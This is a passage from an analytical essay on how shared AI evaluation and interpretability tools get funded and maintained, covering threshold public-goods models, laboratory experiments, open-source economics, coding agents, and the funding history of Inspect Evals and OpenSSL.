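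If the tool is worth only $50,000 to each group, a contribution needs a 40% chance of being pivotal to be worthwhile. There is an equilibrium with twenty contributors under the good estimate, but under the vague one a contribution never has more than a 30% chance of being pivotal, so nobody pays.

McBride proved the general version for single-peaked estimates with the same average, assuming the group would be certain to meet the threshold if everyone contributed. A wider spread never lowers contributions if the good is worth enough relative to the cost of contributing, and in many cases it lowers them if the good is worth little.

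McBride's own experiment only moderately supported these predictions. The players did not maximise their expected earnings, but they contributed more often when they thought their contribution was more likely to be pivotal. Of the earlier experiments he lists, three found that people contribute less when the threshold is more uncertain. A fourth, by Suleiman, Budescu and Rapoport (2001), found that uncertainty could raise contributions when the average threshold was low but reduced them when it was high.

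When the cost is uncertain enough, free riding returns in full, even if contributors can choose their amounts and get refunds. *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2009) studies contributors who know their own valuations but not the others'. If the cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum at least as high as the combined valuations, there is only one equilibrium. In it, each contributor offers half the amount by which its own valuation exceeds the total it expects from the others, or nothing if its valuation is lower than that total.

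For the forty groups, take a cost that could be anything from zero to $4 million. A group that offers *x* while the other 39 offer the same must satisfy

x = (100,000 − 39x)/2

which gives an offer of about $2,440. The total is less than $98,000, and the chance that it covers the cost is 2.4%. If all forty groups offered $50,000, they would have a 50% chance. A single funder with a valuation of $4 million, the same as the groups' combined valuation, would offer $2 million and have that 50% chance by itself.

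The groups can't coordinate on a better equilibrium because none exists. An extra dollar raises the chance of success by the same tiny amount whatever the others do, so no single offer clearly decides the outcome. Real budgets are seldom that uncertain, but the comparison suggests that developers who depend on many small contributors have more to gain from a firm price than developers with one large funder.

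### How often groups succeed in the laboratory

Experiments on threshold goods have found success rates well below what Bagnoli and Lipman's refinement predicts. In Alberti and Cartwright's baseline experiment, groups of five students received 55 tokens each per round and chose how many to put into a group account. If the account reached 125 tokens, each student received 50 more. Otherwise the students got their contributions back. An equal share of the threshold was 25 tokens, so the good was worth twice that share to each student, the same ratio as for the forty groups.

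The groups reached the threshold in 50% of rounds. Earlier studies with the same numbers found rates between 44% and 63%. Alberti and Cartwright report that a meta-analysis by Croson and Marks (2000), *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods*, put the typical range at 40% to 60%.

The meta-analysis found that groups succeed more often when the good is worth more relative to its cost. In Croson and Marks's experiment, with the same five players and threshold, the success rate rose from 33% to 59% when the value to each player rose from 30 tokens to 50. At 75 tokens, the rate was only 63%, so a valuable tool can still quite often fail to get funded.

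The laboratory evidence for refunds is weaker than the theory. Success rates without refunds vary widely. In one version of Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker's (1989) experiment, players lost their contributions if the group fell short. Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi (2013) report in *Too many charities?* that those groups succeeded 31% of the time when the threshold was 44% of their combined tokens, 27% when it was 87%, and 15% when it was 100%. But in their own experiment with a single good and no refunds, they found a success rate of about 80%, which they think may be due to the relatively large reward. Alberti and Cartwright also cite earlier work in which refund rules changed how much contributions varied but had little effect on the success rate.

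Few experiments have tested larger groups. When Alberti and Cartwright compared earlier results, one of their statistical models showed groups of ten succeeding about 28 percentage points less often than groups of five. Two other models, which controlled for different features of the games, showed no clear difference. Most of the ten-player games had been played by only one group, so they are weak evidence about ten funders and even weaker evidence about forty.

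Alberti and Cartwright mainly asked whether it helps if contributors have more to spend. They ran five versions of the game, each lasting 25 rounds, with 120 students.

| Tokens per player | Threshold | Value to each player | Equal share as part of a player's tokens | Success, all rounds | Success, last five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55 | 50 | 20 | 18% | 70% | 72% |
| 70 | 125 | 50 | 36% | 60% | 72% |
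| 55 | 125 | 50 | 45% | 50% | 35% |
| 30 | 125 | 50 | 83% | 65% | 72% |
| 55 | 250 | 100 | 91% | 71% | 76% |

Groups did worst when an equal share took a moderate portion of each player's tokens. A player can then save a substantial amount by holding back and can hope that somebody else will make up the difference. If the share takes nearly all of a player's tokens, everyone knows that the good will fail without them, and if it takes only a few, free riding saves little.

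Players in the middle version were no less generous, contributing 124.7 tokens per round on average, almost exactly the threshold. But their totals varied more, landing about 15 tokens above or below the threshold on average, compared with between 5 and 10 in the other versions. With only four or five groups in each version, this is weak evidence for a precise pattern. Over all 25 rounds, only the two extreme versions differed from the middle one at even the 10% significance level.

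A laboratory with $110,000 to spare, deciding whether to pay $50,000 towards the framework, would be in the difficult middle range. If a large funder provided $1.8 million in seed money, each group's equal share would fall to $5,000, and hardly anyone would gain much by not contributing. A large funder could therefore help even if it would never pay the whole cost.

Professional funders differ from the students in these experiments in ways that could make them more or less likely to succeed. Alberti and Cartwright's students earned £10.70 on average and made anonymous choices on computers. Foundations and institutes can call each other and sign agreements that bind each of them only if the others pay, so a handful of them would probably have a better than 50% chance of covering the minimum cost. The forty small groups outnumber the players in any of these games, don't know how much the others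 value the tool, may not know its exact cost, and might get one attempt instead of 25. For them, a 50% chance looks optimistic unless somebody organises the contributions.

### Several tools competing for the same money

Small contributors may also have to choose between tools. Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi studied this choice in an experiment with 192 participants, who played in fixed groups of four for 12 rounds. Each player had 55 tokens per round. A public good needed 132 of the group's 220 tokens, so a group could fund only one per round, and players lost anything they gave to a good that fell short of 132.

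Players could earn more by cooperating. A player who kept all 55 tokens earned 110 points if the group funded nothing. If all four players gave 33 tokens to the same good in the standard version, each earned 206 points.

The researchers compared a version with one good to three versions with four goods. In the first of these three, the four goods were identical. In the second, one good paid a larger bonus than the rest, and in the third, three goods paid a larger bonus than the original.

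| Goods on offer | Average contribution per player | Rounds in which the group funded a good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One good | 37.4 tokens | About 80% |
| The original and three worse ones | 36.2 tokens | About 80% |
| Four identical goods | 28.3 tokens | 48% |
| The original and three better ones | 27.2 tokens | 37.5% |

Extra options did no harm when one was clearly the best. When several looked equally good, players spread their tokens across them in the early rounds, and about four times as many gave nothing. Adding three better goods left players worse off because they tried to fund one of the new goods but often failed to agree on which. In the two versions with the lowest success rates, about a third of players earned less on average than they would have by keeping all their tokens.

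The experiment suggests that if four similar interpretability libraries depend on the same small laboratories for money, all four could miss funding thresholds that any one of them could have met alone. A single large funder avoids this problem by choosing one library and paying for it. Players lost their contributions to goods that missed the threshold, which probably made the problem worse. Refunds would let contributors try again with a different tool. On the other hand, the players had 12 rounds to coordinate. Corazzini and colleagues kept the groups together to resemble donors who choose between the same charities year after year, but a library that misses its target in the first year may no longer exist in the second.

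### Following the richest contributor

In these experiments everyone had the same number of tokens. Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues gave group members different endowments and different favourite goods in *Pro-Rich and Progressive*, a working paper from Queen's University. They ran the experiment online in 2021 with sixty groups of four, and each group played 12 rounds.

In the main version, the four members had 34, 48, 62 and 76 tokens per round. Each had a favourite good, which paid that member a bonus of 39 points and everyone else 27. The threshold was again 132 tokens, so even the richest member could not fund a good alone. The other three had 144 tokens between them and could fund a good without the richest member only by contributing about 92% of their tokens.

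In about 96% of the successes in this version, the group funded the richest member's favourite good. The poorer members already gave more to that good than to any other in the first round, so they did not need to see the richest member spend heavily first. They could not talk to each other, so they needed some reason to expect everyone to choose the same good, and the richest member's preference gave them one.

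This also seems to have made cooperation easier. Groups reached the threshold in 57% of rounds when members differed in both wealth and preferences, 34% when they differed only in preferences, and 50% when all members were alike. Each version had only fifteen groups, so the smaller of these differences may be due to chance.

In the groups that succeeded most often, the richest members also gave more, about 62 of their 76 tokens, while the poorest gave about 24 of their 34. This is a milder form of Olson's imbalance, because the poorest members still gave most of what they had.

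A funder that would pay half the cost of a tool, but never all of it, could play a similar role for small contributors. If it publicly supported one evaluation framework, they would know where to send their own money, and they might follow it even if each slightly preferred another. Preferences in the experiment were also slight. When the group funded the richest member's favourite at the threshold, each of the others received 159 points from the good, compared with 171 if the group had funded their own favourite. Laboratories with strong reasons to want different tools might be less willing to follow.

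## What changes when software can be copied at almost no cost

In several of the models so far, adding potential contributors made a shared tool harder to fund. Olson similarly expected large groups to fail at collective action where small ones might succeed. But extra users can help, since each is one more organisation that might pay. Whether they help or hurt depends partly on how much they add to the cost. With software that anyone can copy, they add almost nothing, so the threshold *F* stays the same when *N*, the number of potential contributors, grows from ten to a thousand.

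### A fixed cost and more people who might pay it

Oliver and Marwell (1988) argue in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that Olson's claim clearly holds only when the cost of a good rises in proportion to the number of people who share it. In a slightly simplified version of one of their examples, members of a university department share a pool of computer terminals. If everyone needs a terminal, a member who buys one for $500 supplies a tenth of what a ten-person department needs, but only a hundredth of what a hundred-person department needs. The purchase is worthwhile only if the buyer values full access at more than $5,000 in the small department or more than $50,000 in the large one.

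Like the terminals, a hosted service costs more to run as more researchers use it, because they need more GPUs. An evaluation framework can be copied at almost no cost, so an institute deciding whether to fund one by itself can ignore how many others will download it. Their use changes neither what the institute pays nor how much it benefits.

Suppose each of *N* users has a probability *p* of valuing a tool at *F* or more, and that their valuations are independent. One user falls short with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them fall short with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one would pay the whole cost is therefore

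1 − (1 − p)^N

If *p* is 1%, this is 10% for 10 users, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. Oliver and Marwell use the same formula for university computer centres joining BITNET, an early academic network, in the case where a single user has to pay the whole fee.

To see how much the fixed cost matters, compare a framework that costs $200,000 in total, however many people use it, with a hosted service that costs $20,000 per user. Suppose 1% of users would pay at least $200,000, and this share falls with the square of the price, so only 0.01% would pay at least $2 million.

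| Number of users | Chance that one would pay for the framework | Chance that one would pay for the hosted service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 0.3% |

The last column depends on how unequal the users are. If the share of users willing to pay fell only in proportion to the price, so that 0.1% would pay $2 million, the chance for the hosted service would stay near 10% at every group size. Oliver and Marwell's general rule is that a larger group helps when its members' potential contributions vary enough to offset the rise in cost.

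A larger group may also need fewer payers. In another of their examples, users of a computer centre chip in for a $125 software package, and the average user is willing to give $5. If all users are alike, 25 have to pay. If the amounts are skewed, with a few users willing to give much more than the rest, the smallest number that can cover the cost is 15 in a group of 100, 9 in a group of 1,000 and 7 in a group of 10,000. With a symmetric distribution, that number falls only from 20 to 16. Oliver and Marwell say that both distributions have a standard deviation of $1, but the skewed one in their table has a standard deviation of about $2.20, so some of the difference comes from its wider spread.

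Low copying costs don't help when no single user would pay the full cost of building the software. If a $2 million framework is worth $100,000 to each group that uses it, no group would fund it alone, whether there are forty groups or four hundred. Four hundred groups have more money between them, but they still have to organise the contributions.

The formula also assumes that valuations are independent, which seems optimistic for organisations that draw on the same few foundations. Suppose that budgets are tight in half of all years and nobody would pay, while in the other half each user has a 2% chance of being willing to pay. Each user's average chance is still 1%, but with 300 users the chance of finding a funder is 50% instead of 95%, and adding users cannot raise it above 50%.

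Oliver and Marwell's evidence comes mostly from protest movements. One study they cite found that the size of the student body was the only significant predictor of demonstrations on college campuses. In laboratory experiments with groups of up to 100 people, *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* found that large groups could provide a public good much as small ones did, even when each person's contribution made almost no difference. Both findings count against a general rule that large groups fail to act collectively, but neither is about paying for software.

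### More able funders and more waiting

A user who would pay for a tool alone may still wait for someone else to do so. If each user has a 1% chance of being willing to pay alone, a group of 300 has three such users on average. Suppose each of them values the tool at twice its cost and knows how many others would also pay alone. If they play the volunteer's dilemma, the chance that somebody pays is 56% with 100 users, 67% with 300 and 54% with 1,000. Past a certain group size, the chance falls because users' increased waiting for one another outweighs the benefit of having more potential funders.

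Johnson (2002), in *Open Source Software*, models both effects at once. Programmers decide whether to write an improvement that everyone will be able to use. Each knows their own value from it, *v*, and their own cost of writing it, *c*, but not anyone else's. According to Agrawal (2006), in *If Open Source Code Is a Public Good*, a programmer who thinks that somebody else will write it with probability π does so only if

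v − c > π·v

The left side is the gain from doing the work, and the right side is the expected gain from leaving it to others. The rule simplifies to *v*/*c* > 1/(1 − π), so only the ratio of value to cost matters. A programmer who thinks there is a 75% chance that someone else will do the work needs a value more than four times the cost.

In an equilibrium where everyone follows the same rule, all programmers with a ratio above some cutoff *r* write the code. Let *H*(*r*) be the share of the population at or below the cutoff. A programmer exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, and all the others hold back with probability *H*(*r*)^(*N* − 1), so

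r·H(r)^(N − 1) = 1

The chance that nobody writes the code is *H*(*r*)^*N*, which equals *H*(*r*)/*r*.

Suppose 99% of users have a ratio below one and would never build the tool, while the other 1% have ratios spread evenly between one and four.

| Number of users | Chance that at least one would build it alone | Chance that somebody builds it | Average number who build it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
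| 10 | 10% | 9% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 49% | 0.7 |
| 300 | 95% | 66% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 72% | 1.3 |
| Limit as the number grows | 100% | 75% | 1.4 |

As the number of users grows, the cutoff approaches four, the highest ratio anyone has. The chance that nobody builds the tool therefore falls toward one in four, and the average number of builders approaches the natural logarithm of four, about 1.39. Adding users in this case makes the tool more likely to be built, but never certain to be.

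Maurer and Scotchmer (2006), in a review also titled *Open Source Software*, describe Johnson's results similarly. As programmers are added, the code typically becomes more likely to appear, the number who write code approaches a limit, and free riding increases. Total effort stays below the best level for the group because each programmer ignores the benefit to others. Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, place more emphasis on the exception that adding developers does not always raise the chance of success.

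Under the cutoff rule, growth in the number of users makes failure less likely when high ratios of value to cost are rarer than low ones, as in the table, and more likely when high ratios are more common. If ratios are spread evenly from zero to the maximum, the number of users makes no difference. Most users probably value an evaluation framework at far less than it costs to build, so growth seems more likely to help than to hurt.

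Free riding also reduces duplicate work, a benefit that does not appear in models with divisible contributions. With 1,000 users in the example, ten on average would build the tool if they were alone, but only 1.3 do. Agrawal argues that free riding can therefore make open-source development more efficient, as long as someone still does the work.

Waiting may also matter less if people know each other's costs and benefits. *Contribution to Open-Source Product Development* (Mohammadi, 2022) describes a model by Bitzer and colleagues in which everyone has this knowledge and the software will eventually stop being useful. Each user has a last date on which building it would still be worthwhile. The user with the latest date knows that nobody else will build it once the other dates have passed. The others foresee this and wait, so that user gains nothing by delaying and builds it at once. The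 same reasoning might apply to a few institutes that know each other's budgets, but it is unlikely to apply to hundreds of anonymous users.

Mohammadi objects that Johnson's model would fit almost any public good. The model covers a single improvement and leaves out how a project attracts further work after its first release. Early data on open-source projects do show the concentration the model predicts. Lerner and Tirole cite an analysis of 25 million lines of code from 3,149 projects, in which the most active tenth of contributors wrote 72% of the code. This doesn't confirm the model, because the same pattern would appear if a few people enjoyed programming much more than others.

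Dividing a tool into parts reduces how much each contributor has to put in. Benkler, in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and the Nature of the Firm*, argues that once a project has enough potential contributors and small enough parts, the incentive problem becomes trivial and the difficulty shifts to fitting the parts together. In Johnson's less optimistic model, whether division helps depends on whether the number of developers exceeds a critical size.

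If a framework needs ten parts and users have a 66% chance of building each one, they have less than a 2% chance of finishing all ten. At 95% per part, the chance is 60%. A collection of tests is less affected by missing pieces, because each test is useful without the others. Small contributions therefore seem better suited to adding tests to a framework than to building its core.

### When only the best version counts

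Copying also means that funding a second, similar tool adds little. If two institutes each spend $1 million on nearly identical evaluation frameworks, most users will choose the better one. Street lighting is different, because two cities that each spend $1 million on it both get more light.

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the term "best-shot" for goods whose level depends on the largest single contribution instead of the total. If three groups build frameworks with quality scores of 60, 70 and 90, and everyone can copy them, everyone can use the one that scores 90. Hirshleifer contrasted best-shot goods with "weakest-link" goods, such as a sea wall that protects a town only as well as its lowest section. When several organisations hold the same secret test questions, the secrecy is a weakest-link good, because one careless holder can expose the questions.

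With a pure best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, so it is efficient for a single funder to pay. Olson's large member may still pay for everyone, but if it split its budget among several small developers, it would get several worse tools. Funders could share the cost of one framework, but they would first have to agree on which one.

Evaluation frameworks fit this description best when their users need the same features and can switch easily. Maurer and Scotchmer report that about 80% of projects on SourceForge, a site that hosted open-source software, had at most two developers. Some were probably failed attempts to do what a better-known program already did, and the time spent on them was lost.

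The best-shot model fits less well when users have different needs. A framework designed for multiple-choice questions may be of little use for testing whether a model can break into a server, so users may want a separate framework for each. Developers also keep improving frameworks after release, and contributions to the same framework add up. Choosing which framework to support therefore resembles a best-shot problem, while later work on it is more like the standard model.

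Rival versions also help users catch errors. Suppose a framework has a 10% chance of containing a scoring fault that nobody notices. If another team independently writes a second framework with the same chance of a fault, the chance that both are faulty is only 1%. There is an 18% chance that exactly one is faulty, in which case their scores differ and someone can look for the cause. If an unnoticed fault would cost all users a combined $5 million, the second framework cuts their expected loss from $500,000 to at most $50,000, so it would be worth spending up to $450,000 to build it, even if it were no better than the first.

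Forty equal users would each get only $11,250 of that benefit, so none of them would pay for the second framework alone. A funder who cares about the reliability of test results in general might. The calculation also assumes that the teams make independent mistakes. Two frameworks that copy the same scoring code will agree even when that code is wrong, so the easy copying that makes software cheap to share also makes a second framework less useful as a check. Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, which two governments developed separately, could provide this kind of check for any test that both can run.

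Parallel attempts make sense for research tools that may not work at all, because only the best result counts and nobody knows beforehand which attempt will produce it. If each attempt at a new interpretability method has a 30% chance of success, three independent attempts have a 66% chance that at least one succeeds.

### Releasing a tool built for internal use

A tool can become a public good even if no one set out to provide one. Oliver and Marwell needed a simulation program for their own research, and its licence covered the whole computer. Letting other people use it cost them nothing, so they put it where everyone could use it instead of in a private file.

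An AI company that has written an interpretability library for its own researchers faces a similar choice. Suppose the library cost $1.5 million. The company has already spent that money, so it doesn't affect the decision whether to release the library. Writing documentation and removing confidential code might take $50,000 of staff time. If the company expects $120,000 in benefits from the release and a $30,000 loss from helping its rivals, it gains $40,000 by releasing the library.

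The same $40,000 would rarely have changed the decision to build it. If the library had been worth only $1 million to the company's own researchers, the company would not have spent $1.5 million on it, whether or not it planned to release it. The gains from releasing software mostly determine which existing tools become public. They give companies less reason to build tools that only outsiders need.

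One of those gains is that outsiders can improve the software. Lerner and Tirole note that commercial software companies can usually only ask test users to report faults, while users of open-source software can also fix them. Bessen (2002) argues that products also improve when users share feature changes they made for their own purposes. Maurer and Scotchmer cite Henkel's survey of firms that build Linux into their devices, in which 59.9% of the hardware firms said they released code to benefit from others' work on faults, and 57.7% hoped others would develop it further.

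Releasing a tool can also turn a company's way of working into a common standard. Tan and colleagues describe lm-eval-harness, a testing program from the research group EleutherAI, as a de facto industry standard. A company whose format becomes standard can compare its results with others' without rewriting its tests. This benefit is hard to price and depends on how many others adopt the format.

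Lerner and Tirole examine recruitment more closely than the other gains. Outsiders can see who wrote a piece of open-source code, whether it works and how hard the problem was, so a good contribution shows a programmer's ability better than work on a closed product can. Universities can also teach with free code, so some new employees will already know it. But competitors can more easily hire a programmer whose work is visible. Lerner and Tirole report that this fear was one reason given for Apple's decision, under Steve Jobs, to stop crediting key programmers in its products.

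The main drawback of sharing software is that it helps rivals. Maurer and Scotchmer argue that firms can afford to give software away when they profit from something else that stays private, and that they are less likely to do so where competition is intense. They describe a model by Harhoff and colleagues with two competing firms and a manufacturer that can improve whatever they disclose. If the firms compete closely, learn a lot from each other's code and find the improved version expensive to adopt, there is an equilibrium in which neither discloses anything. If adopting the improved version costs less than it is worth and competition is mild enough, there is also an equilibrium in which both disclose.

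Maurer and Scotchmer also describe a model by Henkel in which two firms each need two technologies. Each firm can develop the one that matters more to it, release it and use the other firm's for free. Different needs make free riding less tempting, because neither firm can count on the other to build what it wants most. Maurer and Scotchmer are sceptical of both models, which assume that the firms can't license code to each other.

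AI companies sell access to models, so most of them lose no direct sales by releasing a testing framework. A company could lose more by releasing a tool that reveals how it trains its models, or a set of hacking exercises that a rival could use as training material. A company that worries about accidents at its rivals may see their use of its safety tools as a benefit, so it might release a tool even if it expected no fixes from outsiders or new recruits.

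Companies build internal tools for their own staff, so the tools may suit outsiders poorly. Lerner and Tirole found that open-source projects tended to neglect documentation and easy interfaces, partly because this work shows off a programmer's skill less. An experienced engineer can cope with that, but a small policy institute may not be able to use the tool at all. Somebody still has to pay for the work that would make it usable for the institute, though this funding threshold is smaller than the one for building the tool.

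### Cheaper code and lower thresholds

AI coding agents, which write and test programs with little supervision, can lower the cost of building a shared tool. Suppose an institute values a framework at $1 million and forty small groups value it at $100,000 each. If the framework costs $2 million to build, the institute and the groups have to pool their money. If the cost falls to $800,000, the institute would pay for it alone, and the small groups would get it for free.

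If 1% of users would pay $200,000, as estimated, then under the same square rule, halving the cost to $100,000 raises the share to 4%. Among 100 users, the chance that at least one would pay the full cost rises from 63% to 98%. When more users can fund the tool, they are also more likely to wait for someone else to do it. But in the example based on Johnson's model, halving everyone's cost doubles the highest ratio of value to cost from four to eight, so in a very large population the chance that nobody builds the tool falls from 25% to 12.5%.

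There is little evidence on how far costs have fallen. In their 2026 paper, Tan and colleagues write that coding agents can substantially speed up small open-source projects, including planning, design and the reproduction of research code. Agents also sort incoming bug reports and review proposed changes. But the paper argues for public investment in AI and gives no figures for the cost of a finished tool. It discusses models released in late 2025, so it may understate what newer ones can do.

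Access to the agents is another limit. Tan and colleagues note that developers often have to pay each company a large monthly subscription and work inside that company's software. Open alternatives can connect to the same models, but at several times the price. Agents may therefore save a well-funded institute more than a volunteer. Some projects also resist AI-assisted contributions, so an outsider who can write an improvement cheaply still needs the project to accept it. Hansson (2026), the creator of Ruby on Rails, complains of a growing number of "anti-agent camps" in his opinion piece *Let the agents democratize open source*.

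Writing code is also only part of the cost. Suppose $1.2 million of the framework's $2 million cost is for programming, and the rest is for security checks, expert review of the tests and computing power. If agents cut the programming cost by 90%, the total falls to $920,000, and the institute would now pay alone. Without the institute, the forty groups would have to pool their money even if the code were free. Most of the cost of a sparse autoencoder may be computing power, in which case coding agents would change the threshold very little.

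Cheaper code can also make organisations less willing to pay for a shared tool. A group that can build a basic private version for $40,000 will not pay more than that for a shared one that does the same job. If all forty groups are in this position, the most they would pay together falls from $4 million to $1.6 million. If a shared framework still costs $1.8 million because it needs more thorough checks than a private one, they could no longer fund it even if every group contributed its maximum. The groups would instead spend $1.6 million on forty private frameworks and might get forty slightly different scores for the same model.

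Any of the forty groups could prevent much of this duplication by releasing the version it built for itself early on. The others would then only need to know that it exists and trust it enough to use it. If checking another group's framework costs more than $40,000, each group will still prefer to write its own.

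## Costs that copying does not remove

Many organisations can copy an evaluation framework for almost nothing, but someone has to keep it working, run the machines behind any hosted service, and write new test questions once models have learned the old ones. These costs last as long as people use the tool, so funders who can afford to build it may still be unable to keep it going.

### What upkeep involves

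Software can stop working even if nobody edits it, because the software it relies on changes. Inspect Evals, the collection of tests built on the Inspect framework, depends on code from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. When Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of its code, some tests stopped running. Arcadia Impact (2025), the London organisation that maintained the collection, described the problem in a funding proposal and added that an update can also change a test's behaviour without anyone noticing, which may be worse than a crash because users may trust the wrong score.

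Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe their first eight months of maintaining the collection, when it held more than 70 tests. Before accepting a test, they run leading models on part of it and check that the scores come within 5% of the published ones. Mismatches are fairly common because researchers leave out details such as the exact model settings, and somebody has to find the cause. People also read the logs to check that a model failed because the task was hard, not because a tool was broken. They repeat the manual checks whenever a test's code changes. To save money, contributors often run only 10–20% of a test or spend at most $100, so they can miss rare faults.

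Volunteer engineers added tests in five-week cohorts of five to ten, and a project manager reviewed their plans and code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paid for development and maintenance. Coordinating the volunteers also took money, and Open Philanthropy, a large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, supported that work.

### A three-month funding gap

Arcadia had maintained Inspect Evals under contract to AISI since January 2025. By September the collection had more than 90 tests, and its users included AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, the research organisation RAND, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Arcadia asked AISI to fund the equivalent of 3 full-time workers, up from 1.5. AISI was short of money, and a new requirement to include 20% VAT in the contract reduced the budget further. For September to November, Arcadia expected £53,000, enough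 for the equivalent of 1.2.

Arcadia aimed to respond to bug reports and proposed code changes within three days. From past data, it estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering work to meet that target more than 80% of the time, and it expected to have fewer than 45. The proposal gives no period for these hours, but they are almost certainly weekly. At 40 hours a week, 1.2 full-time workers provide 48 hours. The weekly hours listed for the proposal's six team members total 109 to 133, or about three full-time jobs.

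Arcadia asked for $50,000, which would raise its three-month budget from £53,000 to £90,000 and pay for about 3.0 full-time workers. The budget would rise by 70% and staffing by 150%, so the original budget presumably covered some costs that did not grow with the team. Without the money, Arcadia expected either to stop most code reviews and bug fixes or to cut the time its managers spent on the project.

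It raised the money on Manifund, a website where people propose projects and donors choose which to support. Some donors, called regrantors, decide how to spend budgets that Manifund gives them. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists three who supported Inspect Evals in October 2025. Ryan Kidd, who runs the research training programme MATS, gave $19,997. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave $19,703. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, gave $10,000. Nanda wrote that he had funded whatever remained of the $50,000. The three gifts total $49,700, so other donors had presumably given the other $300.

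Hobbhahn called his gift a sign of support and wrote that a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Nanda agreed that a larger funder should take over in the longer term.

The round succeeded under easier conditions than most of the threshold models assume. Only three people had to agree, and they gave in turn, so the last one knew how much was missing. They were also spending budgets from the same platform. None of them gave on behalf of an organisation the proposal names as a user. That looks like free riding, although a government institute may find it hard to send money through a donation website.

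The money also covered only three months. At £90,000 a quarter, the full team would cost £360,000 a year. If a pool has an 80% chance of reaching its target each quarter, it has only a 41% chance of doing so four quarters in a row.

Small emergency grants were common for this kind of software. In July and August 2025, Manifund's regrantors gave about $18,000 in bridge funding to TransformerLens, an interpretability library, and about $7,000 to the developers of SAELens, a library for sparse autoencoders. When such a grant runs out, a developer may keep working unpaid, as Duong describes in *3 months full-time contributing software to Inspect*. He worked on Inspect for seven months. Hobbhahn gave him $10,000 a month for two of them, and he worked the other five unpaid while he looked for longer-term funding. The maintainers accepted 56 of his code changes, including 25 to Inspect Evals. He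 estimated that he could earn about $15,000 a month in industry, so he in effect contributed about $85,000 of his own time, far more than any of the three regrantors gave to Inspect Evals.

It is unclear whether a larger funder ever took over Inspect Evals. Arcadia hired Jay Bailey, a former engineer at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), as the project's technical lead from October 2025. In an undated forum comment, Bailey, by then head of technology and standards, wrote that AISI was contracting Arcadia to maintain the collection and that a restructure was under way. The package page for AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released in November, lists a different maintainer, a London non-profit called Generality Labs. The page credits AISI, Arcadia and Canada's Vector Institute with helping to found the project but does not identify a current funder.

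### Upkeep that grows with use

A new user can copy a tool for free but may report bugs, ask for features and propose code that someone has to review. Suppose upkeep costs $200,000 a year plus $1,000 for each organisation that uses the tool. The yearly cost is then $240,000 with 40 organisations and $600,000 with 400. If each organisation values the upkeep at $10,000 a year, the total value rises from $400,000 to $4 million, so the tool becomes a much better investment for the group as a whole. But an institute that would pay at most $300,000 a year can cover the cost alone for no more than 100 organisations.

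A tool can lose its single funder because it has become popular. This may have happened to Inspect Evals. Arcadia Impact reported that users and contributors had increased steadily since January 2025, while AISI's budget paid for fewer staff.

AI-generated bug reports add to maintainers' work because AI makes reports much faster to write but doesn't speed up checking as much. Suppose a maintainer takes half an hour to check each report. If 40 reports arrive in a month and half are genuine, the maintainer finds 20 bugs in 20 hours. If 400 arrive and a tenth are genuine, finding 40 bugs takes 200 hours, or five hours per bug instead of one.

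Help Net Security's *Big tech companies step in to support the open source security ecosystem* reports that the maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying outsiders for finding security flaws after AI-generated submissions overwhelmed the scheme. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel project, welcoming a new pooled grant for open-source security, said grant funding alone would not solve the problem. His point makes sense if extra money only pays people to read more bad reports. Maintainers can also use AI agents to sort the reports, which may partly help them keep up.

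Another response is to limit what outsiders can send. Inspect Evals now accepts code changes only from contributors the maintainers have approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload a log that shows it. To produce a log, the reporter has to run the test, which takes more effort than asking a chatbot to write a report.

The maintainers have also stopped adding new tests to the package. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that maintaining quality and compatibility in one package was "not sustainable" as the number of tests grew. Since 8 May 2026, contributors have kept new tests in their own repositories and submitted a short file that points to them.

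This change limits the central team's costs, partly by moving them to the people who write the tests. Arcadia Impact had argued in 2025 that these people have too little incentive to do time-consuming quality checks. Staff at AISI and CAISI had already told Arcadia Impact that they ran their own checks because they did not fully trust the code. If a check takes a day and forty organisations each do their own, they spend forty days on work that one maintainer could do in one.

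### OpenSSL and neglected software

Even an extremely valuable tool can receive little money for upkeep. OpenSSL, an open-source program that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites, had very little funding for upkeep and few people available to deal with security problems before researchers found a flaw in it, called Heartbleed, in 2014. Champion and Hill (2024), in *Sources of Underproduction in Open Source Software*, report that the flaw had been there for more than two years and had left an estimated 24–55% of the most visited websites vulnerable. Estimates of the repair costs ran to hundreds of millions of dollars.

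Suppose a flaw like this costs $300 million to repair, and spending $1 million a year on upkeep would cut the chance of one from 2% a year to 1%. The expected saving is $3 million a year, so the upkeep is worthwhile for the group. But if a million websites share the saving equally, each gains only $3 a year, which is too little to justify organising the others. After Heartbleed, large technology companies began to pay for work on OpenSSL through a joint fund. They had depended on the program for years, but the flaw gave them all an obvious project to support at the same time.

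More money might not have prevented the flaw. OpenSSL was written in C, which has no built-in protection against this type of error, and its complicated design made it hard to inspect. Bug reports about its memory handling also seem to have gone unsorted for a long time, though a larger staff could have helped with that.

Champion and Hill call a program underproduced if it ranks lower in quality than in importance. They studied packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system that volunteers maintain, where they had earlier found at least 4,327 underproduced packages. Contrary to their expectation, each additional person who had uploaded new versions of a package was associated with 14–30% higher odds of underproduction, depending on the statistical model. Having a team as the maintainer made no clear difference.

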